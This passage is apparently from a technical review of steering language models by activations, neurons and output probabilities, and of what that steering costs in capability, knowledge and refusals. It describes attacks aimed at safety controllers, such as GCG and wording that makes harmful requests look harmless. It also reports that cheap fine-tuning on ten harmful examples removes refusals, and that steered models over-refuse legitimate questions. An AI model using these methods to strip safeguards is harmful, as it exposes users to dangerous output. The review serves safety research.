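AlphaSteer shows that a controller can strengthen refusals without much harm to the abilities tested. Because its target is safety, it does not show whether a controller with another purpose can leave safety alone. The same mathematics might make that possible. For example, the builder of a politeness controller could include harmful requests among the inputs that the controller must not affect. Sheng and colleagues did not try this, and the builder could not protect ordinary prompts in the same way, because a politeness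 controller has to act on them.

### A network that sets the strength

A controller can also decide how hard to steer for each prompt. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, train a small neural network to make this decision while the underlying model stays frozen. The network reads the activations in the last third of the model's layers at the end of the prompt. It then produces one overall strength $s$ for the prompt and a weight $w_l$ between 0 and 1 for every layer $l$. The controller adds

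$$\Delta h_l = \alpha\, s\, w_l\, d$$

to the residual stream at each layer while the model writes its answer. The vector $d$ points from the average output vector for phrases like "Sure" and "Of course" to the average for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Training pushes $s$ towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones.

The table shows refusal rates (%) on three sets of toxic or harmful prompts and accuracy (%) on three capability tests, before and after steering.

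| Model | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 → 93.0 | 12.2 → 78.9 | 91.5 → 98.8 | 77.6 → 77.1 | 73.7 → 73.7 | 63.0 → 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.0 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 91.1 → 98.2 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 27.1 → 27.1 | 23.0 → 22.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 → 95.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 | 10.2 → 98.2 | 49.6 → 48.9 | 69.8 → 65.4 | 57.1 → 54.2 |

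No training data came from these tests, so both halves of the table show results on unfamiliar inputs. Hegazy and colleagues call the effect on capability minimal, which is fair for GSM8K, but Mistral lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.9 on MMLU. We can't learn much about knowledge from the smallest model, because it already scored at chance on MMLU and barely above chance on HellaSwag.

A judge rated the steered models' answers to ordinary instructions about as good as the original models' answers, with win rates just under 50 per cent. Unlike HellaSwag's half-finished everyday scenes, those instructions resemble the harmless prompts in the training data. The network may have given some of the HellaSwag scenes a steering strength well above zero. Hegazy and colleagues did not report a test like XSTest, so the large rise in refusals could include refusals of harmless questions that merely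 sound dangerous.

Hegazy and colleagues credit much of the controller's success to its layer weights. When they replaced these with a constant 0.5, the refusal rate on ToxicChat fell from 93.0 to 71.8 per cent. Yet the training error depends only on $s$, so training never adjusts the connections that produce the layer weights. They argue that the weights improve indirectly, because the weights and $s$ are computed from the same internal layer. That would make the weights depend on how harmful a prompt looks, but the network would not learn which layers to steer. The average weight was 0.509, about what untrained connections would produce. Shuffling the weights between layers would show whether their pattern matters.

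Comparisons between such methods depend heavily on how researchers set up the competing ones. Both groups tested an earlier form of conditional steering, which adds a refusal vector only when the activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that it scored zero on GSM8K in all three models, apparently because it misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. Hegazy and colleagues found that the same method lowered the score by only about two points. Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups tested, scored 0 per cent in the first study and 75.4 per cent in the second. A different threshold could explain this gap, so neither study's ranking of methods is very reliable.

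### Limiting the damage in advance

When a controller has to act on ordinary prompts, its builder can still choose the changes that disturb the model least. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with individual neurons, the thousands of intermediate numbers that each feed-forward step computes. It multiplies neuron $j$ by $1 + \Delta_j$, where a positive $\Delta_j$ amplifies the neuron and a negative one dampens it.

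They estimate two quantities for each neuron. The gain $g_j$ is how fast the target behaviour increases as the neuron is amplified, measured by the probability of chosen words such as "unethical" in a refusal. The cost $F_j$ is how sensitive the model's predictions are to the neuron when it continues ordinary text from WikiText-2. They then look for the changes that give the largest total gain within a fixed budget $\epsilon$:

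$$\text{maximise } \sum_j g_j\Delta_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (F_j+\lambda)\,\Delta_j^2 \le \epsilon$$

The constant $\lambda$ prevents extreme changes to neurons whose estimated cost is close to zero. As in the trade-off derived by Wolf and colleagues, the benefit grows in proportion to the change and the cost with its square. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\Delta_j = c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda} \qquad\text{with}\qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}$$

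Suppose two neurons both have a gain of 2, but the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 4, including $\lambda$. With a budget of 0.1, the formula amplifies the first by 40 per cent and the second by 10 per cent, for a total gain of 1.0. Amplifying both by 20 per cent would use the same budget but give a total gain of only 0.8.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to safety, toxicity and hallucination. They measured capability as the average score on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). For each case, they report the setting with the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour.

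| Target and model | Unwanted behaviour (%) | Loss of average capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: Qwen3 4B | 15.50 → 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Toxic text: Qwen3 4B | 19.17 → 1.00 | none |
| Hallucination: Llama 3.1 8B | 17.75 → 0.75 | 0.06 |

The method did less well elsewhere. Llama 3 lost 3.56 points when steered for safety, and hallucination in Qwen3 improved only modestly. But a version that chose neurons by their gain alone and changed them all equally lost 8.56 points on Llama 3 while achieving similar safety. Considering each neuron's side effects therefore seems to help, although the two versions also differ in how many neurons they change.

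The capability tests are a fair check because the cost calculation used only continuations of encyclopedia text. Among the tests of the target behaviour, the safety test used requests from a different collection than the prompts used to build the controller. For toxicity and hallucination, Wu and colleagues drew the examples and the test from the same benchmark, so those results are weaker evidence of how the controller handles unfamiliar prompts. Reporting the lowest rate across several settings also makes the results look somewhat better than choosing one setting in advance would.

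The budget protects only what the reference text exercises. Encyclopedia articles contain hardly any harmful requests, so changing a neuron that matters only for refusing them would appear to do little damage. A toxicity controller could therefore weaken refusals while staying within the budget. An obvious remedy would be to add harmful requests and the model's refusals to the reference text. The method also assumes that the damage from changing one neuron doesn't depend on changes to the others, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If two neurons can stand in for each other, dampening either one alone may appear to do little damage, but dampening both could remove an ability.

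For speed, Wu and colleagues multiply the finished coefficients into the model's weight matrices. The weights are then no longer frozen, but the output is the same as if a controller rescaled the neurons while the model ran. The budget limits the damage, and it works equally well in either form.

A cruder way to limit the damage is to steer only a few of the attention heads that work in parallel at each attention step. Inference-time intervention does this by shifting those heads' outputs, and Hegazy and colleagues used it for comparison. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.7 to 3.0 points on the three capability tests and Mistral's by 1.5 to 1.7. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised refusals on ToxicChat from 29.0 to 89.4 per cent but reduced them on AdvBench from 91.1 to 82.5 per cent. Steering only a few heads evidently does not guarantee small side effects, though researchers designed this method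 to improve truthfulness and it may do better at that.

### Attacks aimed at the controller

An attacker who knows about a controller can try to defeat it. Sheng and colleagues tested this by running GCG against the steered Llama 3.1 8B, with full access to the controller. After 200 rounds of optimisation, the attack succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.5 per cent when the controller added the refusal vector to every prompt and 42.5 per cent without steering. This result is encouraging but covers only one attack on one model.

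An attacker could also search for wording that makes a harmful request's activations look harmless. Hegazy and colleagues identify this as a weakness of their controller. If the network classified such a request as harmless, it would set $s$ close to 0 and the steering would stop. AlphaSteer has the same weakness, because $P$ removes whatever resembles a harmless prompt.

When this happens, the attacker still faces the underlying model's own refusals, so a controller that adds refusals fails fairly safely. A controller for some other behaviour, however, stays on during the attack, and if its vector weakens refusals, the attacker faces a less safe model than the original. The corrections by Li and Kasneci address this more dangerous case, and their results on three unfamiliar attacks are promising. A stronger test would let the attacker optimise prompts against the corrected vector at the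 strength the developer intends to use.

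## Do controllers that act only on output probabilities keep knowledge intact?

A controller that edits activations can disturb the calculations that retrieve facts. A developer can avoid this risk by letting the large model compute its next-token probabilities as usual and adjusting only those probabilities. The controller then leaves the activations at that step unchanged.

A common version of this method takes the adjustment from two small models. One is a base model, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning for the desired behaviour. Dividing the tuned model's probability for a token by its untuned twin's gives a ratio $r$, which shows how much more or less likely the fine-tuning made that token. The controller multiplies the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

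$$P'(y) = \frac{P(y)\,r(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_z P(z)\,r(z)^{\alpha}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad r(y) = \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{P_{\text{untuned}}(y)}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 0 for no control and 1 for the full ratio. The rule adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two small models' logits.

### When reweighting changes an answer

Two invented cases, both with the strength set to 1, show how the rule can help or do harm. In the first, the large model is choosing how to open an answer. In the second, it is about to state a fact.

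| Next token | Large model | Ratio | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: blunt opening | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Style: friendly opening | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Style: other | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fact: correct answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Fact: wrong answer | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Fact: other | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The controller makes the opening friendlier, as intended, but it also makes the wrong answer the most likely one. The large model's internal state still favours the correct answer, but that doesn't help someone who sees only the text.

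The controller changes nothing, meaning $P'(y)$ equals $P(y)$, only if $r(y)^\alpha$ equals the sum in the formula's denominator. That sum is the same for every token, so the ratio $r(y)$ must be constant across all the tokens that the large model might produce. If it is constant across the whole vocabulary, it must be 1, because each small model's probabilities add up to 1. For exact preservation, fine-tuning must therefore have left the small model's predictions unchanged wherever knowledge matters.

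A weaker condition is enough to keep a correct answer $a$ ahead of a wrong answer $b$:

$$\left(\frac{r(b)}{r(a)}\right)^{\alpha} < \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.5, so the wrong answer wins. At a strength of 0.5, the left side is 2, and the correct answer stays ahead by 0.58 to 0.33. If the large model had given the two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the right side would be about 32, and the correct answer would win even with a left side of 4. Facts are therefore safer when the large model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one.

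Controllers that act only on output probabilities also protect the large model's internal state for just one step. The model reads each chosen token before it computes the next one, so a wrong fact early in an answer affects everything after it.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, help explain why the ratio is rarely constant. They analyse models tuned on people's preferences between answers, with a penalty $\beta$ for departing from the untuned model. If the training has reached its optimum, then for token $y_t$ at step $t$

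$$\beta \ln r(y_t) = \text{reward for } y_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V$ is a measure of the reward still to come. The ratio is constant only if all the plausible tokens are equally good by the standard used in training. At a factual step they usually aren't. Training that rewards accuracy would favour the correct answer, but training that rewards pleasing the user might favour a welcome falsehood. In both cases the controller applies the small model's estimate of what is best.

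### Proxy-tuning

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) used this rule to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Scaling up the pretrained model mainly made answers more factual, while scaling up the fine-tuning mainly made them seem more helpful. This suggests that a small tuned model could set the style of an answer while a large pretrained model supplies the facts.

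Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) named the idea proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used a small pair, Llama 2 7B Chat and the pretrained Llama 2 7B, to steer the pretrained 13B and 70B models, and compared the results with Meta's chat versions. The results for the 70B model are below, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Small chat model | Large, pretrained | Large, proxy-tuned | Large chat model |
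|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions): win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K: accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic output | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple-choice accuracy | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: written answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88.1 per cent of the average gap between the pretrained and chat versions at this size, and 91.1 per cent at 13 billion parameters. Results varied widely between benchmarks. For the larger model, the table implies that proxy-tuning closed about 97 per cent of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 53 per cent on GSM8K, and more than 100 per cent on TruthfulQA's written answers.

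The proxy-tuned model's gains over the pretrained model are weak evidence that it kept its knowledge. The pretrained model was bad at following instructions, so its scores understated what it knew and could not fall much. A comparison with the chat model is more useful. The proxy-tuned model's written answers were truthful 92.3 per cent of the time, against 85.8 per cent for the chat model, and almost as often informative (92.8 against 93.8 per cent). Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that proxy-tuning may preserve more knowledge than changing the weights does. But on the multiple-choice version of the same test, the proxy-tuned model scored 9 points lower than the chat model. A model can also avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. When they raised the strength of proxy-tuning from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept improving, but informativeness peaked at 0.4.

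Their trivia experiment is better evidence that the large model's knowledge reaches the output. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on TriviaQA answered 55.8 per cent of the questions correctly by itself. When it guided the 70-billion-parameter model, the large model reached 62.7 per cent, close to the 63.1 per cent it achieved when fine-tuned directly. The small model did not contain the extra facts, so they must have come from the large one.

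Guidance preserved the large model's other abilities less well. In the same kind of experiment on GSM8K, the guided model scored 53.9 per cent and the directly tuned one 67.9. For programming, the small model was a version of Llama specialised in Python. By itself it solved 53.6 per cent of DS-1000 problems, given ten attempts at each. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models solved only 42.8 and 50.6 per cent under its guidance, so the small model did better alone.

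Liu, Han and colleagues also examined which tokens proxy-tuning changed. In solutions to maths problems, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. They take this as a sign that proxy-tuning affects reasoning and style more than facts. The large model's near-certainty about the results could also explain the difference, since a token with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. Style is also hard to separate from content. On TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning promoted phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", which commit the model to a claim.

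Proxy-tuning can also supply new knowledge. OpenAI let outsiders see only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small model on news articles about recent events and used it to reweight the four options. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, although the small model scored only 37.2 per cent by itself.

The small pair normally has to use the same tokens as the large model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining predictions over bytes, the units in which computers store text. When a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models guided Llama 3.1 8B this way, the guided model outperformed both the unguided Llama and the small tuned model.

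Higher strengths give the small pair more influence. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies proxy-tuning to visual reasoning, found improvements at strengths from 0.1 to 1, but performance moved towards that of the small tuned model as the strength approached 1.5. In the factual example above, a strength of 2 would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.80.

### Reproducing fine-tuning exactly

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, reweight a model with its own fine-tuned version instead of a small pair. Their aim is to find out how strongly to tune a model without training it many times. RLHF maximises a reward $R$ minus a penalty $\beta$ times the distance from the original model, the reference. The ideal result gives each whole answer $y$ the probability

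$$P_\beta(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead would multiply the exponent by $\lambda$. Since $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is itself proportional to $P_\beta(y)/P_{\text{ref}}(y)$, this gives

$$P_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P_\beta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Models trained with different penalties are therefore all mixtures of the same two models, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. For example, setting $\lambda$ to 2 approximates a model trained with half the penalty.

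The result is exact for whole answers but only approximate when the controller works token by token. Suppose both models give openings A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the reference model gives two continuations 0.5 each, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After B, there is only one continuation. With $\lambda = 2$, the exact mixture gives A a probability of 0.62, because tuning raised the probability of one of A's continuations. The token-by-token rule uses only the probabilities of the openings themselves, so it gives A a probability of 0.5.

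The approximation worked well for summarising online posts, where the reweighted models performed much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty, even at strengths above 1. Another task was to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything. Moderate strengths reduced invented content, but at a strength of 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

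At a strength of exactly 1, the reference model's probabilities cancel out of the token-by-token rule, so the output is identical to the fine-tuned model's. The answers therefore lack any knowledge the fine-tuning damaged, even though the reference model's weights are frozen and its activations at each step are untouched. Avoiding parameter updates is not enough to preserve knowledge, though Pan and colleagues credit it with doing so, because the result depends on what the ratio contains.

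### Replacing only the uncertain words

In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a small chat model supplies the next word whenever the large model's most likely next token has a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The large model then continues from there. In most of the tests, only about 10 per cent of the final text came from the small model.

The method relies on pretrained models being least certain where tuning would change them. Fei and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions and marked the positions where the chat model's first choice was not among the pretrained model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80 per cent of these positions while flagging only 11 per cent of all positions.

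In the factual example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.7, so nudging would leave it unchanged. If the correct answer were still the large model's most likely one but had a probability of only 0.35, the small model would choose the answer instead, although it probably has less factual knowledge. The rule therefore fully protects the large model's knowledge, but only when the large model is confident.

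Fei and colleagues tested three families of models on 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

| Large model | Measure | Pretrained | Nudged | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Average of 11 | 33.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| | MMLU | 26.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Average of 11 | 12.4 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| | MMLU | 17.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| OLMo 7B | Average of 11 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| | MMLU | 22.5 | 41.3 | 49.8 |

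On average, the nudged models roughly matched the chat versions, but two of the three scored more than 8 points lower on MMLU. In a smaller comparison using 200 questions per benchmark, nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning in each family.

Fei and colleagues also separated the contributions of the large and small models by nudging one large model, Gemma 2 27B, with small models from three families.

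| Small model | GSM8K: alone | GSM8K: nudging Gemma | MMLU: alone | MMLU: nudging Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

The MMLU scores differ by less than 3 points, although the small models' own scores differ by almost 17, so the factual knowledge evidently comes mostly from the large model. The GSM8K scores differ by 31 points and follow the small model's ability, probably because a few badly chosen words can make a solution wrong.

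### Guidance without an untuned twin

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a small language model to score each possible next token by how well it fits people's preferences. The controller multiplies the large model's probabilities by the small model's own:

$$P'(y) \propto P(y)\,P_{\text{small}}(y)^{1/\beta}$$

GenARM has no untuned small model to divide by, which makes it harder to preserve the large model's knowledge exactly. Suppose that a small model gives a correct answer probability 0.15, a wrong one 0.75 and a third 0.10, and that tuning has not changed these probabilities. In proxy-tuning, the ratio of tuned to untuned probability is then 1 for each answer, so the large model's probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying by the small model's probabilities instead, with $\beta = 1$, and renormalizing gives 0.40, 0.57 and 0.04, which makes the wrong answer the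 most likely. GenARM can avoid this because training can reshape its small model's probabilities into pure preference scores. But the small model starts out as an ordinary language model, and training only requires it to score preferred answers above rejected ones, so its original probabilities probably still influence its scores.

The reported results concern preferences, not knowledge. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GenARM won 48 per cent against a directly tuned 7-billion-parameter model and lost 45 per cent. Steering a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter controller achieved more than 70 per cent of the improvement from tuning the larger model directly. A judge comparing general answers could easily miss a modest loss of factual accuracy. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the approach to several preferences at once.

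### One model under two prompts

A controller can work without a second model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run one chat model under two system prompts, a custom one and a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They add $\alpha$ times the difference between the two sets of logits to those from the custom prompt. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate whatever the custom prompt changed. This method avoids introducing another model's errors, but it can still reduce capability.

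In one test, the custom prompt told the model to act as a student who is good at maths. The table gives accuracy on maths problems and on IFEval, the instruction-following test, at strengths of 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Maths as a strong student (%) | IFEval, strict scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 |
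| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 |

Amplifying an instruction to be good at maths lowered all five models' maths scores by 7.5 to 18 points when the strength was set to 2. Four also followed instructions less well than with ordinary prompting. A strength of 1 improved instruction-following in all five and lowered maths scores only slightly, except in Llama, which lost 8 points. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1.

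Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model given a narrow role, such as medical assistant, would refuse questions outside that role. At a strength of 2, Llama refused 81 per cent of off-topic questions, up from 18 per cent, but accepted 44 per cent of legitimate ones, down from 99 per cent. Acceptance fell in all five models, although they describe it as stable.

A better-matched pair of prompts largely solved this problem. The prompt that replaced the default one described an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At a strength of 3, Llama then accepted 96 per cent of legitimate questions and refused 63 per cent of off-topic ones. The two prompts differed mainly in how to treat off-topic questions, so the difference between them probably had little effect on legitimate ones. However, Llama refused only 5 per cent of off-topic questions reworded to trick it, against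 30 per cent with the default prompt at a strength of 2.

### Safety depends on the controller

In the proxy-tuning and nudging experiments, the large models were base models with little safety training to preserve. Proxy-tuning cut toxic output from 67.4 per cent to zero because the small chat model produced none. Fei and colleagues found that nudged models did about as well as chat models on safety prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. These results show that a small model can pass its safety on to a large one. The large model is likely to acquire any blind spots or excessive refusals too. In GenARM, separate small models score helpfulness and harmlessness, and whoever runs the system can adjust the degree of safety by changing the weight of each score.

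A large chat model already refuses harmful requests, and whether those refusals survive steering depends on the same condition as for facts. In the earlier example, the model opens its reply to a harmful request with an apology 95 per cent of the time. At a strength of 1, the apology remains more likely than the other opening unless the ratio is more than 19 to 1 in the other opening's favour. At a strength of 2, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1 is enough to make the other opening more likely.

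Fine-tuning for a fixed format could produce ratios of this size by accident. Liu, Han and colleagues found that their maths models put four hash signs before the final answer in more than 99.7 per cent of solutions, though only the small model had learned this convention. A controller that can impose such an unlikely token could also displace the apology that begins a refusal. ToxiGen would not reveal this, because it tests whether a model continues hateful statements, not whether it refuses dangerous requests. A developer would have to test the combined system on such requests, even if each model refuses them on its own.

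## Does steering cost less than prompting or fine-tuning?

Most of the experiments so far compare a steered model with the same model unmodified. But a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour also has to choose between methods, and a vector that lowers the MMLU score by three points may be the best choice if a prompt or further training would reduce performance more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare 19 activation-steering methods with two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same targets.

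### Plotting effect against cost

SteerScope uses the instruction-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The targets are 500 concepts from a published list of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one that includes the concept and one that avoids it. GPT-4o-mini rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how clearly the controlled model's answers expressed the concept.

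Eleven measures track the side effects. Four cover knowledge, language understanding, easy maths problems and instruction-following, and two are ratings of fluency and of relevance to the user's question. The other five are truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success and false refusals. If $x_j^0$ is the unsteered score on measure $j$, $x_j$ the steered score and $s_j$ the width of the scale, the composite cost is

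$$C = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^0 - x_j}{s_j}$$

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. A cost of 0.10 means that the eleven scores got worse by an average of 10 per cent of their scales. Plotting this cost against concept expression at each steering strength gives a curve for every adjustable method and a single point for each prompt and fine-tuned model.

No activation method on either model expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also having a higher composite cost. The best activation method overall was A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, at composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR learns from the same written instruction that the prompting method uses, so it partly imitates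 prompting. Methods that take a direction straight from average activations, such as CAA, generally had worse trade-offs than methods that learn one by training.

This result puts prompting on the frontier of the trade-off between expressing the concept and preserving other abilities, but prompting does not beat steering at every strength. Strong steering expressed the concept more than the prompt did, and some weak steering slightly improved other abilities. On the smaller model, reversing the direction removed these MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular concept and not from small disturbances in general.

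The result does not depend heavily on the equal weighting. The study drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both effect and cost. In 99.8 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 99.9 per cent on the larger one, no method did. These figures dropped to 89 and 92 per cent when the weights fell mostly on a few measures.

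A bigger problem with the average is that gains cancel losses. If steering raises attack success by 20 points and lowers false refusals by 20 points, the two changes add up to zero, even though a general weakening of refusals would produce this same pattern. A rise of 55 points in attack success with nothing else changed would add only 0.05 to the composite. For a developer who cares mainly about safety, it is more useful to look at those two measures separately.

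The choice of measures can also reverse the ranking. *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, scores only concept expression, relevance and fluency. It found that prompting and fine-tuning beat every steering method on average except ReFT-r1. That method came close to prompting on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma but fell well behind on the 9-billion one. In SteerScope's English tests, A-PSR beats prompting on this three-part score, by 0.95 to 0.84 on the smaller model and 1.18 to 1.03 on the larger one. It scores higher because it expresses the concept more strongly, which outweighs its larger losses of relevance and fluency.

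### The same controllers in other languages

SteerScope also tested each method on matching questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, at one fixed strength per method. All changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, so a model that is worse at Korean does not distort the comparison. The table shows the gain in concept expression in English, the loss of relevance in English, and the average loss of relevance in the other four languages. Concept expression and relevance are each rated from 0 to 2.

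| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: loss of relevance | 9B: concept gain | 9B: loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.51 → 0.70 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.19 → 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
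| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.44 → 0.82 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.67 |

The clearest example of this danger is HyperSteer, which uses a second network to turn a description of the target into a steering vector. On the smaller model, the steered answers expressed the concepts as strongly in the other languages as in English, but lost twice as much relevance as they did in English. A developer who checked only whether steering still produced the concepts in Korean would have missed this loss. The difference-of-means vector, the method most similar to CAA in the comparison, showed the same pattern but had a much weaker effect on the target.

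Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect on the smaller model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency. These 13 include the prompts and the fine-tuned models, so the problem is not limited to activation steering. On the larger model, 14 of 15 methods lost more relevance and ten lost more fluency.

Switching from English to other languages increased the loss of relevance by a similar proportion for prompting and HyperSteer. Prompting's loss grew by about 80 per cent on the smaller model and doubled on the larger one, while HyperSteer's grew by 110 and 85 per cent respectively. Prompting still lost little relevance in the other languages, mainly because it had lost so little in English.

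### Would prompting win on other targets?

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The fixed prompt tells the model to mention the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the larger model in English, it reduced relevance 13 times as much as the prompt written for each concept. In the same setting, A-PSR matched the fixed prompt's concept expression with less than half the loss of relevance, although it was less fluent. So prompting did better than steering only with the prompts written for each concept, and in SteerScope another language model wrote those.

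SteerScope's targets probably favour prompting too. Most are topics for the model to mention, which is what features in a sparse-autoencoder dictionary tend to represent, whereas developers often want to change a disposition such as flattery. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for dispositions but did much worse for identities that require specific content. SteerScope's result may therefore apply more to making a model talk about a topic than to making it more candid.

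The choice of layer may have made steering less effective on the smaller model. Every single-layer method steered at layer 20, which is 77 per cent of the way through the 2-billion-parameter model but 48 per cent of the way through the larger one. Raj found that the best layers were nearer the middle. A single-layer version of A-PSR came much closer to the all-layer version on the larger model than on the smaller one, as one would expect if layer 20 was a poor choice for the smaller model.

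The ratings are also rough. *AxBench* earlier found a correlation of 0.58 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters, but only five people took part and each rated 30 texts. The evidence on full fine-tuning is more limited than the rest, because SteerScope tried it on only 20 concepts, of which 13 to 15 were suitable for the language test. Both models are small, and prompting may work better at larger sizes, since larger models tend to follow instructions more reliably.

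### What fine-tuning does to refusals

The strongest argument for leaving a model's weights alone is that changing them can make the model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They made one pass through the data, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and counted how many answers GPT-4 gave the worst possible score for harm.

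| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Nobody in these experiments was trying to break the model. In a deliberate attempt, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service cost less than 20 US cents and made the model answer nearly any harmful request.

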